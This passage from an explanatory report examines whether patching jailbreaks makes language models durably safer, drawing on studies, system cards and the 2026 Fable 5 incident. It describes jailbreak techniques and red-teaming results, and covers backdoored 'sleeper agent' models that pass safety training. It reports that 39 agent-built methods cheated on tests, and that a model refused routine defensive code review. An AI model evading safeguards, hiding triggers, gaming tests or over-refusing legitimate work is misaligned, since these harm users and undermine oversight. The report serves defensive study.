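| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Training on a few hundred examples almost completely stopped the attack on requests the model had not trained on. But among the versions that brought successes down to zero, even the one that refused the fewest harmless requests refused more than a fifth of them, seven times as many as before. The mildest version refused far fewer harmless requests but still let a quarter of the harmful ones through. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that more data would improve this trade-off. Zero successes in 50 requests is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

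The test requests were new, but they were reworded in the same way as those in the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not report how the retrained models handled other rewordings. Future-tense requests would have been an obvious test, since they had worked on 25% of the requests before the extra training. If the retrained model had refused those too, the patch would have covered more than the past tense. If it hadn't, the model might have learned little more than to refuse more past-tense questions, which would fit the rise in false positives.

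The same paper has some evidence on how far training against one family of attacks protects against another. One model, R2D2, had extra training against GCG's nonsense strings. Past-tense requests worked on it 98% of the time, more than on any of the other seven models in the main comparison. The extra training didn't prevent this high rate, but it may not have caused it, since R2D2 was also the weakest against direct requests.

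Similarly, GPT-4o resisted a known attack better than the older GPT-3.5 did, but was more vulnerable to a new one. Nonsense strings that researchers had developed on another model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 1% of those to GPT-4o. Putting requests in the past tense worked on 47% for GPT-3.5 and 65% for GPT-4o, according to the same automated judge. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take this as a sign that developers can patch known attacks and leave new ones open, although the old strings may also have failed because they did not suit GPT-4o.

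### Training against the answers

Users can disguise a harmful question in many ways, but the answers they want are often similar. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore compared training a model to refuse harmful questions with "unlearning", which makes harmful answers less likely whatever form the question takes. They trained on 100 harmful requests from a standard test set and tested on another 100 from the same set. The training data contained no jailbreaks, so the model had not been trained on any of the attacks used in the test.

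Their own method, Safe Unlearning, compares the probability of a harmful answer during training with its original probability. If *r* is the ratio of the two, part of the quantity that training tries to minimise is

log(1 + *r*^*β*),

where *β* is a positive number that the researchers choose. At the start *r* = 1, and the expression shrinks towards zero as the harmful answer becomes less probable. Once *r* is very small, making it smaller gains almost nothing, which helps to keep the training from damaging the model. Two further terms reward the model for refusing harmful questions and for still answering ordinary ones. Another unlearning method, Circuit Breaker, changes the model's internal representation of harmful answers so that it no longer resembles the original.

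These are the success rates for Llama 3.1 on the 100 requests not in the training data. "Forced opening" means the attacker makes the model begin its answer with words of agreement.

| Attack | No extra training | Trained to refuse | Circuit Breaker | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (question asked directly) | 25% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 68% | 54% | 4% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 91% | 78% | 4% | 1% |
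| GCG | 73% | 68% | 3% | 4% |
| PAIR | 80% | 69% | 7% | 15% |
| Forced opening | 87% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

Refusal training helped little, while both unlearning methods worked against every kind of attack on subjects the training had not covered. Training a model to forget how to steal could also make it less able to explain how to build a bomb, which Zhang and colleagues call a ripple effect. Results on a second model, Mistral, were similar, though PAIR still succeeded 26% of the time after Safe Unlearning.

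Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's internal representations. Adding a jailbreak to a question moved its representation far from that of the plain question, so a model that had learned to recognise plain harmful questions did not recognise the jailbroken version. The representations of harmful answers stayed close together, even across different subjects, and many of the answers shared steps or phrases. Lowering the probability of some harmful answers therefore lowered the probability of others.

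Whether the training removed the harmful knowledge is less clear. It also suppressed harmless openings such as "Here's a plan" after harmful questions, and a model that can't begin an answer may still contain the rest of it. Specific harmful steps became very improbable too, which is stronger evidence that the knowledge was removed but doesn't prove it. The study did not check whether a little further training would bring the answers back.

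The side effects varied by model and method. After Safe Unlearning, Llama refused 30% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 4%, but after Circuit Breaker it refused only 5%. Safe Unlearning raised Mistral's refusal rate on these questions from 3% to 7%. The models mostly kept related harmless knowledge. They gave useful answers to at least 97 of 100 questions that tested it, such as how a city's water supply works after unlearning how to contaminate one.

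Unlearning worked worst on requests that don't depend on a fixed body of knowledge. A persuasive article full of false claims can take many forms, whereas instructions for a weapon tend to involve the same steps. Zhang and colleagues also found more failures on subtle discrimination and on requests that are harmful only in certain contexts. The method therefore seems better at preventing help with weapons than at preventing propaganda.

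Good results against a fixed list of attack methods can also be short-lived. Peng and colleagues note that attackers publicly broke representation rerouting, the technique behind Circuit Breaker, within hours of its release. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR adapt their prompts to the model, but in ways their designers chose in advance, whereas a person can switch to a different approach when one fails.

### Planted behaviours that survive training

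Training can also make a problem harder to find without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input, then misbehave. A survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), reports that this behaviour could survive the usual kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. In some cases, the models became better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

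For example, suppose a model always misbehaves when it sees a secret word, and also misbehaves on 5% of inputs containing similar words. Testers who don't know the secret word find only the failures on similar words, and the developer trains the model to behave well on those inputs. The measured failure rate falls from 5% to zero, but the secret word still triggers misbehavior every time. The testers also no longer see the failures that might have led them to the secret word.

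*Sleeper Agents* shows that a model can pass every test based on the failures testers found and still have the original fault. A developer who trains on one jailbreak template after another could end up in a similar position if the model learns to tell the known templates apart from everything else. But the paper doesn't show that patching ordinary jailbreaks tends to hide them, because it studied planted behaviours. Someone has to train a planted trigger into the model, and it can be an arbitrary word or phrase that no one would guess. An ordinary jailbreak works because the safety training failed to cover some way of asking, and slightly changed versions usually work too, which makes the weakness easier to find by searching.

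Later research on consistency training, a different technique, gives another reason for caution. This technique teaches a model to respond to a request under pressure, or inside a jailbreak, as it would to the plain request. Irpan and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a remedy for jailbreaks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani from the same year that it can reinforce bad tendencies a model already has. This makes sense, because a model that copies its own answers to plain requests will copy the bad ones too.

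### Ten failures and the tests held back

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, is more encouraging about training. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten common failures, including jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and checked the score before trying again. It could continue for up to 48 hours.

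Each failure had three to five tests that counted towards the score. For every test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. For example, shares of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. The jailbreak tests used nonsense strings, role-play and rewritten requests. A method that stopped only one of these would score zero, so the agents had a strong reason to look for a more general method.

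The researchers also held back one test for each failure and never mentioned it to the agents. This test had to involve the same underlying mechanism as the others but use a different subject, scenario or format. Chen and colleagues use deception to illustrate why the mechanism must be the same. Lying under pressure and lying because a user said to are different problems, and a fix for one may not help with the other. The held-back tests therefore measure how well a fix carries over to new cases of the same problem. For jailbreaks, the held-back test used a family of attacks that was missing from the other tests and a different grading method.

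The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-back test for all ten failures. From the leading methods, the researchers chose those with the best held-back results for further checks, and these also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a separate audit, another AI system invented new scenarios, and the trained models behaved better for almost every failure. The audit result is the least biased of these because nobody had used the audit to choose the methods.

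The breadth of the tests mattered a great deal, because methods developed against a single test brought little or no overall improvement on others. In a follow-up on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave three teams of agents only one test each. A typical agent's best method achieved 69%, 24% or 79% of the possible improvement, depending on the test. When the researchers tried each team's winning method on three other tests of harmful requests, the average change was close to zero. For every team, one score rose and two fell. In an experiment on prompt injection, the winning method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on its own test and 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

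A developer who patches one report at a time can end up with a patch that works very well against the reported attack but does nothing against others, even when the people or agents designing it try hundreds of methods. Requiring a patch to improve results on several kinds of jailbreak at once seems much more promising, although Chen and colleagues did not compare the two approaches on real reports.

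A single test also rewarded models for refusing too much, which would have given the agents an easy way to win if the researchers hadn't checked for false positives. On two of the three jailbreak tests, methods that failed this check achieved 80% and 95% of the possible improvement on average, while those that passed achieved 29% and 43%. The worst of the failed methods left a model that answered only 6% of harmless requests, far below the required minimum of 58%.

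The broader methods also lowered scores on a standard test of instruction following for all ten failures, by roughly 10 to 12 points for jailbreaks and four others. The researchers' check for lost abilities could rule out a collapse, but it was too coarse to reject drops of that size. A company would probably want to know about a 10-point drop before releasing a patch.

Higher scores did not always mean better behaviour in new situations. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from across the ranking for deception. On a scale where lower is safer, the lowest-ranked method scored 8.1, one near the middle scored 5.4 and the top-ranked one scored 5.7. The middle method also achieved most of the improvement on prompt injection. Eight methods are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that tuning a patch further against known attacks may soon stop helping with unknown ones.

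Chen and colleagues found that 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods involved cheating. Ten of these used training data that copied the format of a test, and none of the ten reached the top three. A developer's staff could do the same unintentionally by writing training examples that look too much like the attacks they will use to check the patch.

Most of the models in this study were small by current standards, with two to seven billion parameters. In one larger trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model's audit score rose to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But Claude Sonnet 5 had been working to improve that same score, so the trial provides little evidence about attacks outside the audit. Chen and colleagues also point out that agents can't work on a failure that nobody has written a test for, and a new family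 of jailbreaks has no test until someone reports it.

### Variants and new families

On this evidence, text patterns mostly stop a template and its close copies. A classifier trained on many imitations can stop other attacks in the same family, and refusal training can stop a known rewording when it is used on new subjects. Unlearning, and training against several kinds of jailbreak at once, can also protect against families missing from the training data. The evidence for protection against these missing families comes mainly from small models and published attack methods, so the protection may not hold for a leading model attacked by someone who knows the defence.

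Unseen variants are an easier test than a new family because a variant keeps most of the original attack. Morse code and a simple letter cipher, for example, both produce text that looks nothing like ordinary language, so a classifier could block both without being able to decode either. It could not detect a harmful request rephrased in the past tense this way, because the request is still ordinary prose. The researchers also choose their variants before they see how the patch performs, while an adaptive attacker chooses afterwards and keeps whatever works.

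Stopping variants is still very useful. People who attack ordinary software often return to flaws close to ones already patched, and in Majumdar and Chavan's model, progress is much faster when each repair closes a whole family. But success against variants doesn't show how many families remain.

Researchers could test more directly whether a patch covers new families by leaving out one whole family at a time. With ten known families, they would build a patch from nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they had left out each family once. The average result would be a reasonable forecast for the next new family, if that family is about as different from the known ones as they are from each other. The weekly retrained detector would have failed such a test on GCG and AutoDAN, which differ greatly from the hand-written templates of 2023.

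## Repeated testing by expert attackers

An old prompt's failure on a new model doesn't show how long it would take to find one that works. Expert testers can measure this directly by attacking the model until they succeed and recording the hours. Like rerunning old prompts, this method avoids the distortions of counting reports.

Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, because most serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests of those models, gives hacking as an example. A hacker needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and finding a separate jailbreak for each would soon become impractical. Suppose a task takes 100 exchanges and fails if the safeguards block any of them. A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards in 95% of exchanges would complete the task less than 1% of the time, while one that works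 in 99.9% of exchanges would complete it about 90% of the time.

### What affects the recorded time

The hours needed to find a jailbreak depend on the tester as well as the model. An expert may do in an afternoon what would take a novice weeks, so a change of testers between two tests can look like a change in the safeguards.

How long testers take to find a jailbreak also depends on their access. Developers often let trusted testers see things that ordinary users can't, such as the exact wording of a policy or which filter blocked a message. This shortens the search, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. If testers get more access to the second model than to the first, they may need no more hours to jailbreak it, even if its defenses have improved.

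Testers also need a rule for when to stop. A team that stops at the first harmful answer will record a shorter time than one that continues until its jailbreak works on most requests. If a team gives up after 40 hours without a success, we know only that a first success takes more than 40 hours. Leaving out such tests and averaging the rest would make the model look easier to break than it is.

Finally, OpenAI notes that its outside testers have worked on several launches and build up knowledge and techniques over time. If a model becomes three times as hard to break while the testers become three times as fast, the recorded time to break it stays the same. New testers would avoid this problem but might differ in skill. The fairest comparison would probably randomly assign similarly skilled people to the old model or the new one.

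### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known measurement of this kind is in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The report compared two unnamed leading AI systems released six months apart. An expert searched each for a universal jailbreak that would get the system to comply with most requests for help with biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long.

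AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. The jailbroken systems reliably gave forbidden information, and it was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. The second system was harder to break than the first, but once someone had broken it, its safeguards gave little further protection.

The two times measure slightly different things, because the expert broke the first system with an attack that was already public, while the second required a new one. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent inventing the public attack. If, for example, the expert would have needed three hours to break the first system without it, the time to find a new attack would have little more than doubled, and most of the 40-fold increase would have come from blocking a known one.

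The 40-fold increase is still real for an attacker who can look up public jailbreaks, but it is a less reliable measure of how many weaknesses remain. If explanation (b) is right, and developers have blocked the known templates without fixing the underlying weaknesses, an expert should need little more time than before to find a new attack. Testing this would require knowing how long it took to find a new attack on each system, and AISI published that time only for the second.

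Learning by the testers would distort the comparison in the other direction. If AISI's testers had become twice as fast in those six months, then at their original speed the second system would have taken them about 84 times as long as the first.

Chance could also produce a large difference, since the time to a first success varies from one attempt to the next. If two systems are equally hard to break and success arrives at random at a steady rate, the second will take at least *r* times as long as the first with probability

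1/(1 + *r*).

For *r* = 42, the ratio of seven hours to 10 minutes, this probability is about 2.3%, so chance is unlikely to explain a ratio this large in any one pair of tests. But AISI presented this pair as an example of significant progress, and someone who picks a striking pair from many tests will find ratios this large more than 2.3% of the time.

AISI adds that a system's compliance may not indicate the actual risk, because compliance doesn't measure whether the information is correct or usable by a novice. AISI also expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

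### Large differences between subjects and companies

Davies, whose team did this work, calls the time to a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. He also found that the progress is uneven. On a single model, jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different companies took anywhere from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

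The comparison within one model is more informative because the same team attacked the same model, so differences in general skill or model intelligence can hardly explain a 30-fold gap. Davies attributes the gap to the work companies have put into protecting a small set of subjects.

AISI gives two reasons why biology is easier to defend than other subjects. Some companies add monitoring models that look only for biological misuse. Biological information that could be misused also has fewer harmless uses than such information in some other subjects, so a developer can block more of it without refusing legitimate requests. Even within a well-defended subject, AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

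These results support explanation (a), that attacks have become harder to find, but only for some subjects on some models. They also suggest that public reports would be slow to reflect this progress. A hobbyist who wants a chatbot to produce insults or malware is making the kind of request for which Davies's team broke the safeguards in 10 minutes. Davies says a new model can look very robust in the developer's report, and then people on Twitter quickly post its toxic answers. The report and the posts can both be accurate because they concern different requests.

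AISI tested whether smarter models resist jailbreaks better without any special effort, since they should recognise more disguised requests. In data from a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks (*R*² = 0.097). Davies sees a slight upward trend in the same data, but it is far smaller than the 40-fold change that he credits to targeted investment.

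A correlation across models can't prove what caused the improvement, and GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability. AISI also describes how greater capability could make a system easier to attack. If a model understands an obscure language or code and the weaker model monitoring it does not, an attacker can hold a conversation with the model that the monitor can't follow.

AISI credits the progress to better safety training, additional real-time monitoring, and more effort to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Patching is therefore part of the explanation, but the recorded times can't show how much it contributed. If a company added a new classifier and fixed 20 reported jailbreaks in the same six months, a single figure would reflect the combined effect of both.

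### Bounties and the definition of success

AISI mentions Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as one of several monitoring measures. In one trial of these filters, Anthropic counted a method only if it unlocked all ten forbidden queries. A method that unlocked nine would not have counted, even though it would have worked for someone who needed only one of those nine answers. Participants in a later bounty did find a universal jailbreak, and Davies says his team also found attacks on the classifiers and worked with Anthropic to fix them.

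A test that ends without a universal jailbreak provides some evidence. If testers spend *H* hours without finding one, and successes occur at a steady rate, they can be 95% confident that the average time to a first success is at least *H*/3 hours. For example, 600 hours without a success would suggest an average of at least 200 hours.

That figure applies only to people like those who took part. A private bounty recruits a limited group, who may have similar backgrounds and have read the same research. A public challenge attracts people with other methods, and one of them may succeed in an afternoon. If nobody finds a universal jailbreak in a private test and someone soon finds one in a public test, the reason may be that a larger and more varied group made more attempts, rather than that the safeguards became weaker in between.

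### Several rounds on GPT-5.6 Sol

Most published tests record how long it took to find one jailbreak. The time needed to find the next one, after the developer has fixed the first, is more useful for judging patches. AISI and OpenAI came close to measuring this in 2026, when they tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, in several rounds. AISI reported the jailbreaks it found, OpenAI changed the system in response, and AISI attacked again. The testers already had some experience with OpenAI's safeguards, since OpenAI lists an AISI test of the safeguards on the previous model, GPT-5.5.

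AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks on its own, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. The jailbreaks also did not appear to reduce the model's hacking ability on public tests.

AISI had far more access than a real attacker would. The testers could read OpenAI's exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they immediately saw how the classifiers had labelled each message. An outsider would have to infer all this from refusals. AISI's result therefore doesn't show that a criminal could have done the same within hours. Nor is the time it took comparable with the seven hours from 2025, which concerned biological misuse on a different system.

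By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. This fits explanation (b) better than the 2025 result does, because it suggests that the fixes stopped the reported attacks but not others of the same kind. OpenAI does not report any AISI test of the final fixes, though it planned more testing with AISI.

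OpenAI did not publish how long each round took, which would have been the most useful figure. "Often within hours" could describe rounds of two, five and twelve hours, which would mean that each repair made the next jailbreak harder to find. It could also describe rounds of three hours each, which would mean either that the repairs did little beyond stopping the reported jailbreaks or that AISI's testers were learning as fast as OpenAI was improving the system.

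OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an A100, a common AI chip. It tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the model completed 10.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak, and none after further repairs.

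The fall from 10% to zero applies to that one attack. The repair stopped a known jailbreak across many tasks, which is a stronger result than blocking a single prompt, but OpenAI reports no similar figure for a new jailbreak that it developed after the repair.

### Tests of a later model

OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it mainly strengthened the filters and monitors around the model, while for Astra it put more work into training the model itself to refuse.

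OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of attack on the whole system, including its filters. First, the company reran earlier jailbreaks. None of the previously reported jailbreaks for hacking produced a working exploit on ExploitBench, which tests whether the model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Second, it tried systematic variations of established attacks, which also failed. Third, it searched for new methods and found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. It then took measures against these jailbreaks as well.

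Explanation (a) predicts the results of the first two tests, which suggest that the repairs covered more than the exact wording of old jailbreaks. The third test shows that the model still had weaknesses that neither the old attacks nor their variations had exposed. OpenAI doesn't report how long the first new jailbreak took to find, so it isn't clear whether finding one had become harder.

Four private testing firms also attacked each model:

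| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated search | Over 700,000 hours of computing | About 200,000 hours for one part of the search, counting only the model under attack |
| Result of that search | Universal jailbreaks, the best of which no longer worked after repairs | Additional jailbreaks, followed by repairs |
| Four private firms | Reported findings, all of which OpenAI says it addressed before launch | No jailbreak that met the criteria |
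| AISI | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round | No test described in the section on jailbreaks |

The private firms' results are encouraging, but the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra differed. The firms testing GPT-5.6 Sol could read the monitor's reasoning, while OpenAI mentions only feedback on blocking decisions for those testing Astra. A jailbreak of Astra had to unlock behaviour that the policies forbid and preserve the model's ability to do the task. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the firms spent, so outsiders can't calculate how long an average search would take. No equivalent of AISI's rounds on GPT-5.6 Sol has been published for Astra, so there is no later result from the team that had been most successful.

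OpenAI measured a large improvement in refusal rates on a fixed set of prompts. Without its surrounding filters, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 97.3% of those in one of the biology categories, compared with 5.8%. But other AI models had written these prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to do badly. The gap exaggerates the improvement for the same reason that old jailbreaks tend to fail on newer models.

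OpenAI took two precautions against this. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that it had not used to create Astra's training data. It also ran a separate test in which attackers could change their approach over several messages, and Astra again did better than earlier models. This is more convincing evidence of general improvement, though the attackers were OpenAI's own.

Outside tests by SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, support the same conclusion. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of harmless ones. In SecureBio's test of Astra, that model refused about 83% of the high-risk prompts and answered about 95% of the harmless ones, so it refused more of both. These tests measure whether a model refuses dangerous questions, and an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak for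 questions the model already answers.

### Whether a higher cost of attack is enough

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. OpenAI considers it likely that some will exist for any model, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Defenses that experts can defeat can still be useful, just as a safe is useful even though an expert with a drill can open it.

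Making jailbreaks take longer to find stops some people, and attackers who fail repeatedly also risk losing their accounts. Of 1,000 people who want help with something harmful, 900 might give up after an hour and 100 might keep trying for a full day. Raising the time needed from 10 minutes to seven hours would stop the 900, but the 100 who continue may include the most dangerous people.

Attackers who share what they find reduce the work for everyone else. One expert can spend seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and post it for others to copy in minutes. If 420 people use it, the search averages one minute per person. Such sharing is a good reason to patch public jailbreaks even when the weakness behind them remains. Blocking a published template forces the next attacker to search again or wait for somebody else to do so. A seven-hour search protects the public much better if each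 jailbreak stops working soon after it spreads.

AISI expects that safeguards won't prevent all misuse, because building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper, and some later models will have weak safeguards or none. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. Some call this delay an "adaptation buffer".

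The delay may be short. AISI cites estimates that openly downloadable models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Anyone who downloads such a model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off its filters. Someone who can get the same help from an open model does not need to put seven hours of expert work into a closed one.

Automation could also make closed models easier to attack. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does the searching, seven hours may be time it ran unattended. Measuring protection in expert hours would then overstate it, and testers would also have to record the computing cost and the number of messages sent.

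Developers can automate the search as well, with the advantages that they can see inside their own safeguards and start before the model is public. An attacker's automated search may also need many messages, which gives the developer more chances to notice it and suspend the account. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the 700,000 hours of computing that OpenAI spent on GPT-5.6 would cost $1.4 million, more than most criminals could afford. But the developer has to keep searching after finding one jailbreak, because an attacker needs only one.

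OpenAI says its newer attacking models find more weaknesses with the same amount of computing, and attackers' tools will presumably improve too. For the past two years, Davies's team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. He thinks developers are still a long way from stopping a determined attacker.

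## The Fable 5 jailbreak report and its patch in 2026

Most jailbreak reports stay between the finder and the developer. One report from June 2026 led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models, so outsiders can follow the case from discovery to repair. However, most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic.

### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 only for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The two are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic, this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

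Anthropic says that before the release, the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. CyberScoop reports 1,000 hours. If successes come at a steady rate, even 1,000 hours without one suggests that similar testers would need at least 330 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak.

The first public claim of a jailbreak came within 48 hours. Pliny the Liberator, who later announced a universal jailbreak in July but withheld it, said his team had obtained exploit code and the model's system prompt, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Faces Jailbreak Claims and Security Concerns*. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general public information. OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* adds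 that the method got past the model's own refusals but left the separate classifiers working. Anthropic doesn't treat a leaked system prompt as a security problem because it publishes its system prompts.

Amazon's report had far greater consequences. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. At about 5:20 p.m., a letter from the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality,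 so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Few outsiders have read Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read a copy Anthropic gave her. She explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

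In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic. The company tried the same tasks on other models, and several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Fable 5 had just refused to look for flaws, and the new request got it to reveal them anyway. That makes the request a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if it unlocked only routine defensive work. Moussouris argues that it was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix.

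### Why officials disagreed

Officials thought the danger was much greater. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the bypass had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic objected that other models could do the same, but officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

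Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave the fullest on-the-record statement at a House hearing in July. Asked about reports of a call from Amazon's chief executive, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He referred questions about the analysis to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). None of these accounts includes a technical result from the government that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

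Anthropic and the administration may have been judging different things. Anthropic compared what the jailbroken model had produced with what weaker models could produce. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level set by Mythos. On that view, the concern is what a bypass might unlock next. Anthropic had itself encouraged this concern by arguing that the first Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly, an argument Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

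Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because weaker models could also find the flaws in the test code. A better test would use code with flaws that only Fable 5 can find and check whether the technique gets the model to reveal them.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company never refused a fix and had received no details. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of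 using the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence there was, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks.

### What the 99% measures

Anthropic patched the reported bypass by training a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases. In a small fraction of cases, the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

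The 99% figure is the share of attempts using Amazon's technique that the classifier stops. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made, how much they varied, or whether anyone tried to adapt the technique to the new classifier. The figure also doesn't cover other techniques, so it would still be 99% if someone invented one that worked 40% of the time.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate.

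CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the patch, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". This is some evidence of their strength, because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls. But Anthropic doesn't report the testing hours, methods or success rates. Amazon's researchers had also already bypassed the old safeguards, which received the same rating, so the rating doesn't show that new techniques will fail.

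### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a more detailed account of this policy, which sorts hacking-related requests into four groups. "Dual use" means both attackers and defenders need the skill.

| Group | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers were meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
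| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, or finding flaws that other models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, or fixing known flaws | Allow, with some mistakes |

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless or low-risk requests that it blocks as a precaution. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

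Suppose a classifier scores how dangerous each request looks, from 0 to 100, and undisguised harmful requests score at least 80. If the classifier blocks scores of 80 or more, a disguise that lowers the score by 10 points will get a harmful request that scored 85 through. If it blocks scores of 50 or more, it still stops that request, which now scores 75. The same disguise would let through a request that scored 55, but that request was probably harmless. A disguise that lowers the score by 40 points would get the harmful request past either threshold.

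According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique only got around refusals in the margin, where Fable 5 blocks harmless requests. A wide margin can therefore increase the number of reported jailbreaks while making the model safer, because people can get around blocks on harmless requests too. If Fable 5 had reviewed the code when first asked, Amazon's researchers would have had no refusal to get around.

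### Scoring jailbreaks instead of counting them

Anthropic is developing its draft severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and wants the whole industry to use it. The first outline, on 30 June, had the same four criteria as the fuller draft: capability gain (how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools), breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability.

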